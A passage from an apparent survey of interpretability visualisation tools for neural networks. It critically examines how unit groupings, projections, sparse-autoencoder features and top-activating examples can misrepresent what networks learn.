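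s(w) = E[h_t − h_{t−1} | word t is w]

Averaging is necessary because the same word can have different effects after different text. The average contains one number for each unit, which can be positive or negative. RNNVis uses these numbers to cluster the units and words together, then links each cluster of units to the clusters of words that affect it.

The strength of a link between a cluster of units and a cluster of words is the average response of all those units to all those words, so opposite responses can cancel out, as they can in NeurFlow's tree. In one network, two units responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell" with opposite signs. A user can see such differences by clicking on a word, which colours each unit by its own response.

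RNNVis also lets users start by typing in a sentence. They can see how much each cluster of units changes at every word, and click on a word to highlight the clusters that respond most. An expert used this to compare two versions of a restaurant review that made the same points in a different order. The word "though" produced a larger negative response after praise for the food than after a complaint about the staff.

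The same expert found a problem when "bad" and "worst" did not appear in the display for a 50-unit network trained to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. This led to a check of the data, which contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. Ming and colleagues balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and trained the network again. Its test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared in the display.

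The diagnosis is convincing, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Ming and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the reviews before or after setting aside the test data. If they did it before, copies of the same review could have appeared in both the training and test sets, inflating the new accuracy.

### A tree of units for one image

In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare an image with a version an attacker has altered to fool the network. Their tool covers the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units in their main example. For each unit, it enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and keeps the area where activation is above a threshold. It then arranges units with similar areas in a tree.

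When a user selects a branch, the tool shows the parts of the image that activate every unit in the branch (the intersection) and the parts that activate at least one (the union).

In one example, the network classified an image of a cat correctly but classified an altered version of it as a dog. To find the units involved, the tool copied small squares from the altered image into the original, one at a time, and recorded how far the probability of "cat" fell. It then ranked the units by how much their areas overlapped with the squares that lowered the probability most. Unit 403 ranked near the top, although its contribution to the class score had barely changed. The unit's area had moved from the cat's face to the cat's feet, which comparing the scores alone would not have shown.

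The researchers then moved up the tree from unit 403 to a group of three units and a larger group of 36.

| Group | Image | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | original | face | face and a foot |
| 3 units | altered | feet | feet |
| 36 units | original | nothing | almost the whole image |
| 36 units | altered | feet | mostly the lower body |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack makes many units respond to the feet instead of the face. The intersection for the altered image is good evidence, because it includes only areas to which all 36 units respond. The empty intersection for the original image is much weaker evidence, because it would also be empty if 35 units responded to the face and one responded only to the tail. A map of how many units respond at each point would distinguish a group with one exception from a group with nothing in common.

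The researchers also explored the tree from the top down, using a photograph of a plane. One branch contained 28 units that responded to the plane's body and wheels, and another contained 17 that responded to the sky above it. A third contained 95 units that did not respond to any part of the picture. The researchers call these units "dead", and one expert suggested that finding them could help engineers make networks smaller. However, a unit that detects cats' ears should also not respond to a photograph of a plane, so an engineer would need to check a unit's responses to many other images before removing it.

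### Named concepts as groups: CAN

The groups in the previous tools come from the network's activations or from user-defined subsets. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, to compare two image models. A user might go from "animal" to "dog" to "sled dog", and at each step bars show the share of each model's units that detect the concept.

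CAN connects units to concepts using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It runs a set of images through both CLIP and the network. A unit gets a high score for "dog" if the images that activate it strongly are also those that CLIP matches to "dog". CAN counts the unit as a dog detector if the score is above 0.16, a threshold from an earlier study of whether people found such labels convincing. The user can change the threshold.

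CAN links concepts and units in both directions. Clicking on a concept enlarges the dots for the units that match it best, and selecting some of these dots shows the images that most activate those units. Each unit also has a list of its best-matching concepts, and clicking on one leads to that concept's place in the hierarchy.

These images can reveal differences between units matched to the same concept. Li, Jeong and colleagues trained one model on 550 classes of artificial objects and another on 450 classes of natural ones. Both had units that matched "sled dog". The images for the first model's units showed dogs at work and their sleds. The images for the second model's units showed huskies and similar dogs, mostly in residential areas. A user who looked only at the bars would have concluded that the models had learned the same concept.

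The labels can also be wrong. Some units that responded to dogs got the labels "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey", probably because CLIP had learned from photographs with pets' names in their captions. Many units for animals and birds got vague labels such as "juvenile" and "adult". A user who looked at the images would easily recognise a pet's name as a mistake, but a user who searched for "dog" might never find a unit that CAN had labelled "Leo".

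The threshold also affects comparisons between models. CAN compared two image models and found that a vision transformer had a smaller share of units for most concepts than a convolutional network. Li, Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the two represent concepts. But they used the same threshold for both without calibrating it for each model, so the transformer's scores may just tend to be lower.

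Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, present a method that finds visual concepts in two networks and identifies which ones they share and which are unique to one of them.

### Starting from a surprising input

A user can start with a group and drill down to a few example inputs. The user can also start with an input, such as a photograph that the network has misclassified, then find the units that responded to it and the groups that contain those units.

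The direction matters in the earlier example with wheels and fur. A user who goes down from the "wheel" group to unit 2's strongest example doesn't see that the unit also responds to fur. If the user instead starts from image D, which shows fur, they find unit 2 among the most active units and see that it belongs to the "wheel" group.

Browsing a large network from groups down to units and images can show only a small share of the data. If a tool displayed ten images for each of InceptionV1's 5,488 units, a user who opened every unit would see at most 54,880 images, less than 5% of the training set. These are the images that activate some unit most strongly, so an ordinary photograph that causes an error may never appear. To examine such a photograph, the user can start from it and work back to the units and groups.

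Most of the five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer asked to see all the features active on a given piece of text. The tool lists many features in a table, but a user can test a piece of text against only one feature at a time. Some students also found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. The snippets on display were too short for them to tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Reading the full article would often settle the question.

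Working back from an input to its strongest units can also mislead, because those units may be strong on every input. Starting from a misclassified photograph in Summit's data, a user might well arrive at one of the five units that fired regardless of content. Ranking units by how far their activations exceed their usual values helps, as does comparing the misclassified input with similar inputs that the network classified correctly. ActiVis is well suited to this comparison because it can show both kinds of input in adjacent rows. Even a clear difference shows only that a unit may have caused the error. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the network's answer changes.

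### What the user studies measured

Most studies of these tools record whether people liked them. Li, Jeong and colleagues interviewed three people, who found CAN intuitive but disagreed about how useful its concept hierarchy was. Li, Wang and colleagues guided two experts through prepared examples, then asked for comments. In the ConceptViz study, Li and colleagues collected participants' ratings but did not score their conclusions. Kerrigan and colleagues used practice questions to check that the students could read SAEfarer's displays, but left the main session open-ended and analysed the interviews that followed.

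High user ratings are weak evidence that a drill-down view works, because people can enjoy a tool and still reach the wrong conclusion. A tidy display with clear labels may even make them more confident in a mistake.

A few studies measured whether people's judgments were correct. The NeuroCartography study tested whether people could tell a group's members from random intruders. Ming and colleagues showed four experts two restaurant review networks, one trained before the data was balanced and one after, and asked which performed better. All four chose correctly and noticed that the better network captured more negative words. However, four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16, and the experts judged only one pair of networks.

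More recent experiments test the last step of a drill-down, from a unit or feature to its inputs. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a study that began with 21 participants, who looked at the five images that most activated a feature, named the concept, then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to other images. This is a better test than asking whether the examples seem clear, because a wrong interpretation should lead to wrong predictions. But the study covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. The researchers also removed participants whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague, which probably made the features look easier to interpret. *VITAL* (2025) similarly tests feature visualisations by asking people to predict how covering parts of an image will affect a unit.

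*NeuroViz* (2026) compares a new visualisation of neural network training with six established tools, but its stated measures are usability, perceived workload and perceived trust. Trust is useful only if the tool is trustworthy, and comparing more tools on these measures cannot establish that.

*AgentGUI* (2026) provides a better model for an experiment, although it studies records of AI agents' actions rather than activations. Eight participants answered factual questions about these records using both a new interface and an existing one. Half started with each interface, so that practice would not favour either. With the new interface, they answered 93% of the questions correctly and took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the existing one.

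No published experiment of this kind seems to cover the complete route from a group to its units and inputs. *Complex Cognition* (2026) explains why such experiments are rare for complex visual tools. Uncontrolled differences can cast doubt on the results, while strict controls make an experiment much more complicated and may prevent it from going ahead. As a compromise, the paper suggests testing a system's core parts separately.

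Researchers could test how much the links between groups and inputs help by moving some units into the wrong groups, giving others false labels, and asking people to find the errors. Half the participants would use the full tool, and the other half would see the groups and labels but be unable to open the groups. Researchers would then compare how many errors each half found and how many correct groups each half wrongly rejected.

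## When a group misdescribes its members

Researchers would plant the errors in such an experiment deliberately, but the ordinary steps of building a summary can produce similar ones. A group's average may not resemble any of the vectors used to compute it, and running the same program again can produce different groups. The display usually looks just as tidy with these errors as without them, so finding them requires a calculation on the recorded activations.

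### What averaging does to a mixed group

Suppose a grid cell in an activation atlas holds equal numbers of k kinds of activation vector. All the vectors have length 1, and vectors of different kinds are at right angles. If activations are never negative, this means different kinds share no active units. The average vector then has length 1/√k, and its cosine with each kind is also 1/√k.

| Kinds in the cell | Length of the average, and its cosine with each kind | Angle between the average and each kind |
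|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 10 | 0.32 | 72° |

If a cell contains vectors for two kinds of thing, such as wheels and fur, the average lies halfway between them. An image optimised to match that average will tend to activate both sets of units at once, although no vector in the cell has both sets active. The icon might show something like a furry wheel, which a reader could mistake for a discovery about the network.

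Rathore and colleagues found such a mixture with TopoAct. One node in layer mixed5a contained 398 vectors from photographs, including some of oystercatchers (wading birds) and Brittany spaniels. The icon for the average vector seemed to combine the left profile of a bird's face with the right profile of a dog's. The photographs beside the icon show both animals.

Differences in vector length can hide one kind altogether. If the wheel vectors have length 10 and the fur vectors have length 1, the average has a cosine of 0.995 with the wheel vectors and 0.10 with the fur vectors. The icon will show a wheel, even though half the vectors in the cell come from fur.

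### A measure of spread

A single number can warn readers about many mixed groups. Scale each of the group's n vectors to length 1, call them v_1 to v_n, and let m be their average. Then

|m|² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j v_i · v_j

Because the vectors have length 1, each product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between v_i and v_j. The squared length of the average vector therefore equals the average cosine over all pairs, counting each vector with itself. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 1/k if they are split equally among k unrelated directions. A cell with 2,500 vectors has over six million pairs, but the program only has to add up the 2,500 vectors.

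A tool could show this number beside the member count. A reader could expect a cell labeled "2,400 vectors, 0.85" to be fairly uniform, and would have reason to open one labeled "2,400 vectors, 0.30". Including each vector's similarity to itself inflates the number for small groups. Ten unrelated vectors, for example, score 0.1. The average over pairs of different vectors is (n|m|² − 1)/(n − 1), which gives 0 in this example.

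The number also needs a baseline. Some units fire on almost every image, so even vectors drawn at random from a layer are somewhat alike. If a random sample from the layer scores 0.28, the vectors in a cell that scores 0.30 are barely more alike than the random ones.

Two different cells can have the same score. A cell with two tight, unrelated kinds of members in equal numbers scores about 0.5, and so does a cell with one loose kind whose pairs all have cosines near 0.5. A histogram of the cosines between members separates the two cases, because about half the values are near 1 and half near 0 in the first cell, while all are near 0.5 in the second. Comparing each member with the average doesn't separate them, since the typical cosine is 0.71 in both.

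A small minority barely affects the score. If 90% of the vectors are of one kind and 10% are of an unrelated kind, the score is 0.82, and the average has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the majority and 0.11 with the minority. To find the minority, a user has to look at the members least like the average, but few tools display them.

### How a projection changes the neighbours

UMAP links each vector to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, then places the vectors as points on a plane, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. t-SNE works similarly but uses a setting called perplexity instead of the number of neighbours. Both methods can distort the data.

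The repulsion can create a gap in the map that isn't in the data. If vectors change gradually from sand to water but few lie in between, the few links across the middle may be too weak to hold the two sides together, and the map then shows two separate clusters.

A flat map can place unrelated vectors close together because it has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. A layer with 512 units can have 512 vectors at right angles to one another, all equally far apart. On a flat map, at most three points can be equally far apart, so some of the vectors have to be placed closer together than they should be.

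A large region of the map probably contains many vectors, but its size is a poor guide to how varied they are. Each vector has about the same number of links whether its neighbours are close or distant, so a thousand nearly identical vectors can cover as much of the map as a thousand varied ones.

The best measurements of these distortions come from biology. Single-cell genomics records the activity of thousands of genes in each of many biological cells, so its data form a table like the one for activations, with biological cells as rows and genes as columns. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each biological cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 1 minus their Jaccard similarity, was consistently above 0.7 for both UMAP and t-SNE. At a distance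 of 0.7, the sets share about 14 of the 30 neighbours. The overlap generally got worse as the datasets grew, which is a concern for an atlas of a million vectors.

The map also distorted relationships between groups. Chari and Pachter ranked biological cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original rankings. They also picked out small sets of cells that were equally far apart. On the map, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest rose by a factor of 4 to 200, and sets that had been close together looked the same as sets that had been far apart.

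In one test, two datasets were merged using two different methods. Both methods mixed the datasets to a similar degree in the original measurements, but UMAP made one result look well mixed and the other unmixed. In another test, random, evenly spread data placed on a map already fitted to real biological cells took on a structure like that of the real data. Adding activations from a new dataset to an existing atlas carries the same risk.

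Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange biological cells in the shape of an elephant to show how arbitrary a layout can be. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP or t-SNE. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

### The reply from defenders of UMAP and t-SNE

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but argued that it was based on the wrong measures. Biologists mostly want to see which biological cells belong together, and the methods don't aim to preserve distances, so Lause and colleagues looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map.

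| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | Elephant and principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Original neighbours that remain neighbours | over 15%, but under 40% | under 5% |
| Accuracy of predicting a cell's type from its neighbours on the map | over 90% | under 62% |

Most neighbours on a UMAP or t-SNE map were therefore not the nearest neighbours in the original data, but they were usually of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated data with known types and got the same result.

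Lause and colleagues have the stronger argument about the elephant, because a layout that mixes the types is plainly worse than one that separates them. But they agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances, and they advise against using map coordinates in further calculations. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data.

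An activation atlas goes further than this advice allows because it uses the map coordinates to decide which vectors to average. The average may still be reasonable if a grid cell mostly contains vectors of one type. But activation vectors from image patches have no agreed types, so we can't assume the 90% figure applies to them.

A developer can measure an atlas's distortion by taking a few thousand random vectors, finding each one's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space, and counting how many of them fall in the same grid cell as the vector or an adjacent one. A low count means the map has separated similar vectors. The spread measure detects the opposite error, where the map has put dissimilar vectors in one cell. Colouring each cell by both numbers would show readers where the map is unreliable.

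*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents distortions, a software package for viewing these errors in UMAP and t-SNE plots. The paper lists exaggerated differences between clusters, lost differences in density and apparent paths that don't exist. *scBubbletree* examined maps of over 1.3 million mouse brain cells and found that points a given distance apart on a map had been a wide range of distances apart in the data before projection. This is another reason to distrust the apparent paths between regions of an atlas.

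### Whether the same groups come back

Clustering the original vectors avoids the errors of projection, but the result still depends on several choices, including the distance measure. Among the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the first and third are closest by ordinary distance, at 1.4, while the first and second are 9 apart. By angle, the first and second are identical, and the third is at a right angle to both.

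The random seed can also matter, because k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres. Suppose four units have coordinates (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). The natural division into two groups is left and right. But if the starting centres are (0, 0) and (0, 1), the algorithm divides the units into bottom and top, then stops because each unit is closer to its own group's centre than to the other. The total squared distance to the centres is 9 for this division and only 1 for left and right. Running the program several times with different seeds and keeping the division with the lowest total usually avoids this.

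The number of groups is harder to choose, because k-means returns as many groups as it is set to find, whether or not the data contain that many. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) scores each candidate number of clusters of units by comparing the distances within clusters to a random baseline. If the best score is close to zero, the clusters are hardly tighter than chance, and the method also tests whether the units can be separated at all.

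The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. It considers every pair of items and asks whether each grouping puts them together. Let T₁ and T₂ be the numbers of pairs that the two groupings put together, B the number that both put together, and N the total number of pairs. The index is

(B − T₁T₂/N) / ((T₁ + T₂)/2 − T₁T₂/N)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones with the same group sizes. Suppose one run divides six units into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 pairs, the first run puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and both put 4 together. By chance, both would put an average of 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs together, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, where 6.5 is the average of 6 and 7. Without the correction for chance, the score would be 0.67, because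 the runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs (4 together and 6 apart).

A developer could repeat the clustering with different seeds and on different random halves of the inputs, then report the average index. Large groups dominate the index because a group of 100 units contains 4,950 pairs, while a group of five contains only ten. A small group could change completely between runs with little effect on the index. It would therefore help to show, beside each group, its average Jaccard similarity to its closest match in each repeat.

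TopoAct gives users a simple version of this check. Its online demonstration has six versions of each layer's graph, combining three amounts of overlap between intervals with two ways of setting the distance at which vectors count as close. One uses 1,000 for every layer, and the other adapts the distance to each layer, giving 1,750 in mixed4a and 260 in mixed5b. In mixed5b, the fixed distance is nearly four times the adapted one, so it could merge vectors that the adapted one separates. A branch that appears in all six versions is less likely to depend on one setting.

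Stability doesn't prove that a group is meaningful, because a method can make the same mistake every time. A UMAP layout that separates the clusters doesn't independently confirm them either. Chari and Pachter point out that common software packages use the same nearest-neighbour graph for clustering and layout, so an error in the graph affects both.

### Different features from the same data

In language models, the instability can start with the features themselves, before any grouping. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

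Feature 100 in one run has no special relationship with feature 100 in another, so the researchers first had to match features across runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect the features, and once on the decoder directions, which the features add to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

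By this standard, the two runs shared only 42% of their features. In larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. The features found in all nine runs tended to be the ones that fired most often.

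Some of the missing features aren't noise. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run fired on characters inside longer words, and the average cosine between the two was only 0.10. A map built from the first run could have a region for legal citations that includes this feature, while a map built from the second might not.

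Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similarities between the features of neighbouring layers in that collection may therefore partly reflect the shared seed. A researcher who follows a feature from layer to layer would need autoencoders with different seeds to rule this out.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappeared more often in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. The average rate was about 75%. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The earlier study used other models, mostly larger autoencoders and a stricter test that included the encoder, so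 the two results don't contradict each other.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Switching off unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off stable ones, even when four times as many were switched off to allow for their weaker activity.

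Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together their directions covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, three features spaced 120 degrees apart on a plane can reconstruct any point on it. If another run learns the same three directions turned by 60 degrees, it can reconstruct the points equally well, but the closest directions in the two runs have a cosine of only 0.5 and don't count as a match. Since the plane is reproducible but the choice of three features is arbitrary, it would be more honest to show such features on a map as one region than as separate findings.

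An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when few of its features reappear in another autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2b, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had strict matches. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two autoencoders trained on the full 500 million tokens probably wouldn't match completely either, so the smaller sample probably accounts for only part of the remaining 71 percentage points.

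Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) suspect that part of the problem is the encoder, which estimates all the feature strengths in one quick step. Their method instead searches for the best strengths for each input during training. On real models, its agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for the directions and 35.9% higher for the strengths than the average of six existing methods.

They also made artificial data from known features, so they could check whether an autoencoder had found the right ones. A common type of autoencoder learned directions whose average cosine with the true ones was 0.98 when there were about 3,000 true features, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. Agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the directions, which makes it a useful check on real models, where nobody knows the true features. But runs can also share an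 error. Feature absorption, for instance, results from how autoencoders are trained, so a new seed won't necessarily remove it.

A map could show how often each feature reappears across training runs. Measuring this requires training several autoencoders but no human judgement. If most of a group's features appear in only one run, a reader should not treat the group as a fact about the model.

### What the sample leaves out

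A summary can't show kinds of activation that its sample lacks, but the larger the sample, the rarer a missing kind is likely to be. If a kind makes up a share p of all activation vectors, the probability that n independently drawn vectors include none of it is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a kind is absent from a million vectors, this suggests that it makes up less than about three in a million of all vectors. If it is absent from TopoAct's 300,000, this suggests a share of less than about one in 100,000. These limits apply only to data like those in the sample.

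An atlas can easily miss small objects because it keeps only one position per image. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain a wristwatch that covers two of the 196 positions in mixed4c. Ignoring the excluded edges, the sample would include about ten wristwatch vectors. Even if all of them fell in one otherwise empty cell, they might not meet the atlas notebook's threshold for drawing an icon. In TopoAct, DBSCAN starts a cluster only where at least five vectors are close together, and would otherwise leave the wristwatch vectors out.

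A rare kind of input can also be hidden in a larger group. If ten wristwatch vectors join 2,490 unrelated vectors that all point the same way, the average has a cosine of 0.004 with the wristwatches. The spread measure is 0.99, so the cell looks almost uniform. A finer grid might separate the ten, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that the choice of grid is arbitrary.

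To find rare kinds that the summary misses, a developer can collect a new set of vectors and measure how far each lies from the nearest group's average. If, say, 3% are much farther away than the original members, the summary probably lacks groups for them, and the developer can look at the images they came from. The developer can also draw a sample for variety instead of at random. Farthest-point sampling does this by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those already chosen, so it favours unusual vectors. It can't show how common they are, so the developer would still need a random sample for the member counts.

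Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on both random and farthest-point samples. Random samples gave better reconstructions, but farthest-point samples gave features whose automatic descriptions predicted their activations better in 79% of comparisons. The choice of sample can therefore affect the features as well as the groups made from them.

### Removing a group and removing its members

Units that respond to similar inputs can have different effects on the output. For example, two units might both fire on fur, but one raises the score for "dog" and the other lowers it. A researcher can check for this by switching off each unit, then the whole group, and comparing the changes in the score. The table shows hypothetical changes in a class score for groups of two units.

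| Group | Remove unit 1 | Remove unit 2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Opposite contributions | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Backups for each other | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The second pair would look irrelevant if we only tested removing both units together, although both matter. Testing only one unit at a time would miss the third pair, although the network needs one of its two units.

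The result also needs a comparison, because removing many units from a layer usually does some harm. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes a suitable test for groups of units clustered by the connections between them. The test switches off all the group's units in one layer, then does the same for 100 random sets of the same size from that layer. A group counts as important only if it contains at least 5% of the layer's units, the network's accuracy drops by more than one percentage point, and the drop is significantly larger than for the random sets.

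Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to a range of image classifiers. They also clustered units by how closely their activations rose and fell together, much like the grouping methods described earlier. They compared each group with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. If the grouping were meaningless, removing a group would do more damage than removing any of the random sets about one time in 20.

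Groups did unusually large damage more often than chance would predict, but they weren't always more damaging than random sets on average. Both can be true because the main statistic gives extra weight to the most damaging groups. It averages −log p across groups, where p is a group's rank among the random sets, written as a fraction that is lowest for the most damage. The value expected by chance is about 0.98. If half the groups did more damage than every random set (p = 0.025) and the other half did less than every random set (p = 0.975), the statistic would be about 1.86, although the average rank would be in the middle. A good overall result therefore doesn't mean that every group is unusually damaging, and a tool should show each group's result separately.

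Hod and colleagues also squared the correlations between units before clustering, so two units that always responded in opposite ways counted as closely related. The resulting groups can therefore contain units that don't respond alike.

As in the NeurFlow tests, random sets can be too weak a comparison, especially if the group's units are much more active than the rest of the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues adjusted for differences in activity when they removed more of the weaker features, and a test of units could draw random sets with average activations similar to the group's. To test the grouping rather than the choice of units, a researcher could keep the same units but shuffle them among the groups. If the shuffled groups have equally distinct effects on the output, the original grouping was no better than a random one.

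Reconstruction error can confuse the results of tests on autoencoder features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoided this by comparing the model's output from the full reconstruction with its output from the reconstruction minus one feature. They repeated the removal in many contexts and found that few features changed the output in a consistent direction. Features linked to copying a word from earlier in the prompt had particularly varied effects, as expected, because the word to copy keeps changing. A group of copying features could therefore do one job and still look inconsistent if the researcher tracked the score of a single word.

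*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares features from different training runs by removing a feature from one autoencoder, removing its match from the other, and comparing the two changes in the output. If removing the match changes the output in the same direction but by half as much, the pair barely passes, so passing doesn't mean the two features are interchangeable. The method also tries weighted combinations of several features, in case one run has split what the other learned as a single feature.

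If removing a group has little effect, the network may still use it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that help the model choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Removing 15 of these features together reduced the model's average preference for the correct name only from 3.71 to 3.33, and it still chose correctly on 98.4% of the prompts. Single features had measurable effects, so the group contributed to the model's choice, but other parts of the network could evidently make up for most of its loss.

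## When example inputs mislead about a unit

Switching off a unit shows whether the network needs it, but a user has to look at inputs to learn what the unit responds to. Example photographs and sentences are easy to understand, but they can mislead because the tool usually selects only those that activate the unit most strongly in a single dataset. In the earlier example with wheels and fur, the strongest image alone would have shown only half of what the unit responded to.

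### One unit with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied what individual units in BERT's last layer respond to. They recorded one activation vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, then read the ten sentences that most activated a unit. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with the dates of historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have suggested a convincing but different explanation of the unit.

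To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
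| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Two people could see patterns in the top sentences, but the patterns changed depending on the collection. Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

A random direction mixes all 768 units arbitrarily, yet its top sentences had a pattern as often as a single unit's did. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

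Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how the activation vectors are arranged. The four collections occupy separate regions of the space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town may all be on one modern estate, even though houses don't generally become more modern towards the north.

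A better test uses the whole range of activations. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of unit and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of combinations showed such a trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some units do have a consistent relationship with certain words, but most relationships found in one collection did not hold in all of them.

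People's readiness to see patterns also contributed to the illusion. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. Unusual sentences contributed too. One question about a rap lyric was among the top ten for 56 different units, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of the Quora sentences.

The study covers one model and mainly its last layer. SAE features might keep their meanings across datasets better than units do, since they are trained to separate the meanings that units mix. Comparing top examples from several datasets would test this.

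### What lower activations reveal

A unit's behaviour can also change within a single dataset as its activation falls. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes each unit separately at five levels of activation.

They build on a method that uses photographs in which people have outlined and named objects, scenes and colours. The method marks the areas where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then looks for the concept whose outlines best overlap those areas, as measured by Jaccard similarity. A later version also tries combinations such as "street and not building".

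La Rosa and colleagues use k-means to divide a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then find the best combination of three concepts for each range. The table gives results for the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier. The first column of figures comes from 128 random units.

| Range of activation | Units with no specific concept | Average overlap with best label | Share of active area inside label |
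|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 0.27 | 54% |
| Second | 37% | 0.15 | 49% |
| Third | 1% | 0.12 | 33% |
| Fourth | 0% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Highest | 0% | 0.09 | 22% |

In the lowest activation range, the best label was usually something like "black or blue or grey". The method gave the same kind of label in every range for untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues treat it as the default for activations that don't represent anything specific. These labels score highest because they cover so much of every photograph, so a tool that ranked labels by overlap would put the least informative ones first.

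Even in the highest activation range, on average only 22% of the active area lay inside the region that the best available label described. The units may respond to things that nobody had outlined, or the activation maps may be too coarse to follow an outline.

The middle activation ranges showed two kinds of behaviour. Unit 455 responded to streets at several activation levels, and the settings became more specific as its activation rose. A label based on its top examples would have the right subject but be too narrow. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges, so its top examples would not show what it responded to in the other ranges.

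La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic across all five activation ranges. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations put the figure at 31%. As La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge, both figures depend on subjective judgments about which concepts are related, but the difference is too large to ignore. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that the network uses several of the ranges to reach its decisions, and that the lower ones aren't just noise.

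### How feature visualisations can mislead

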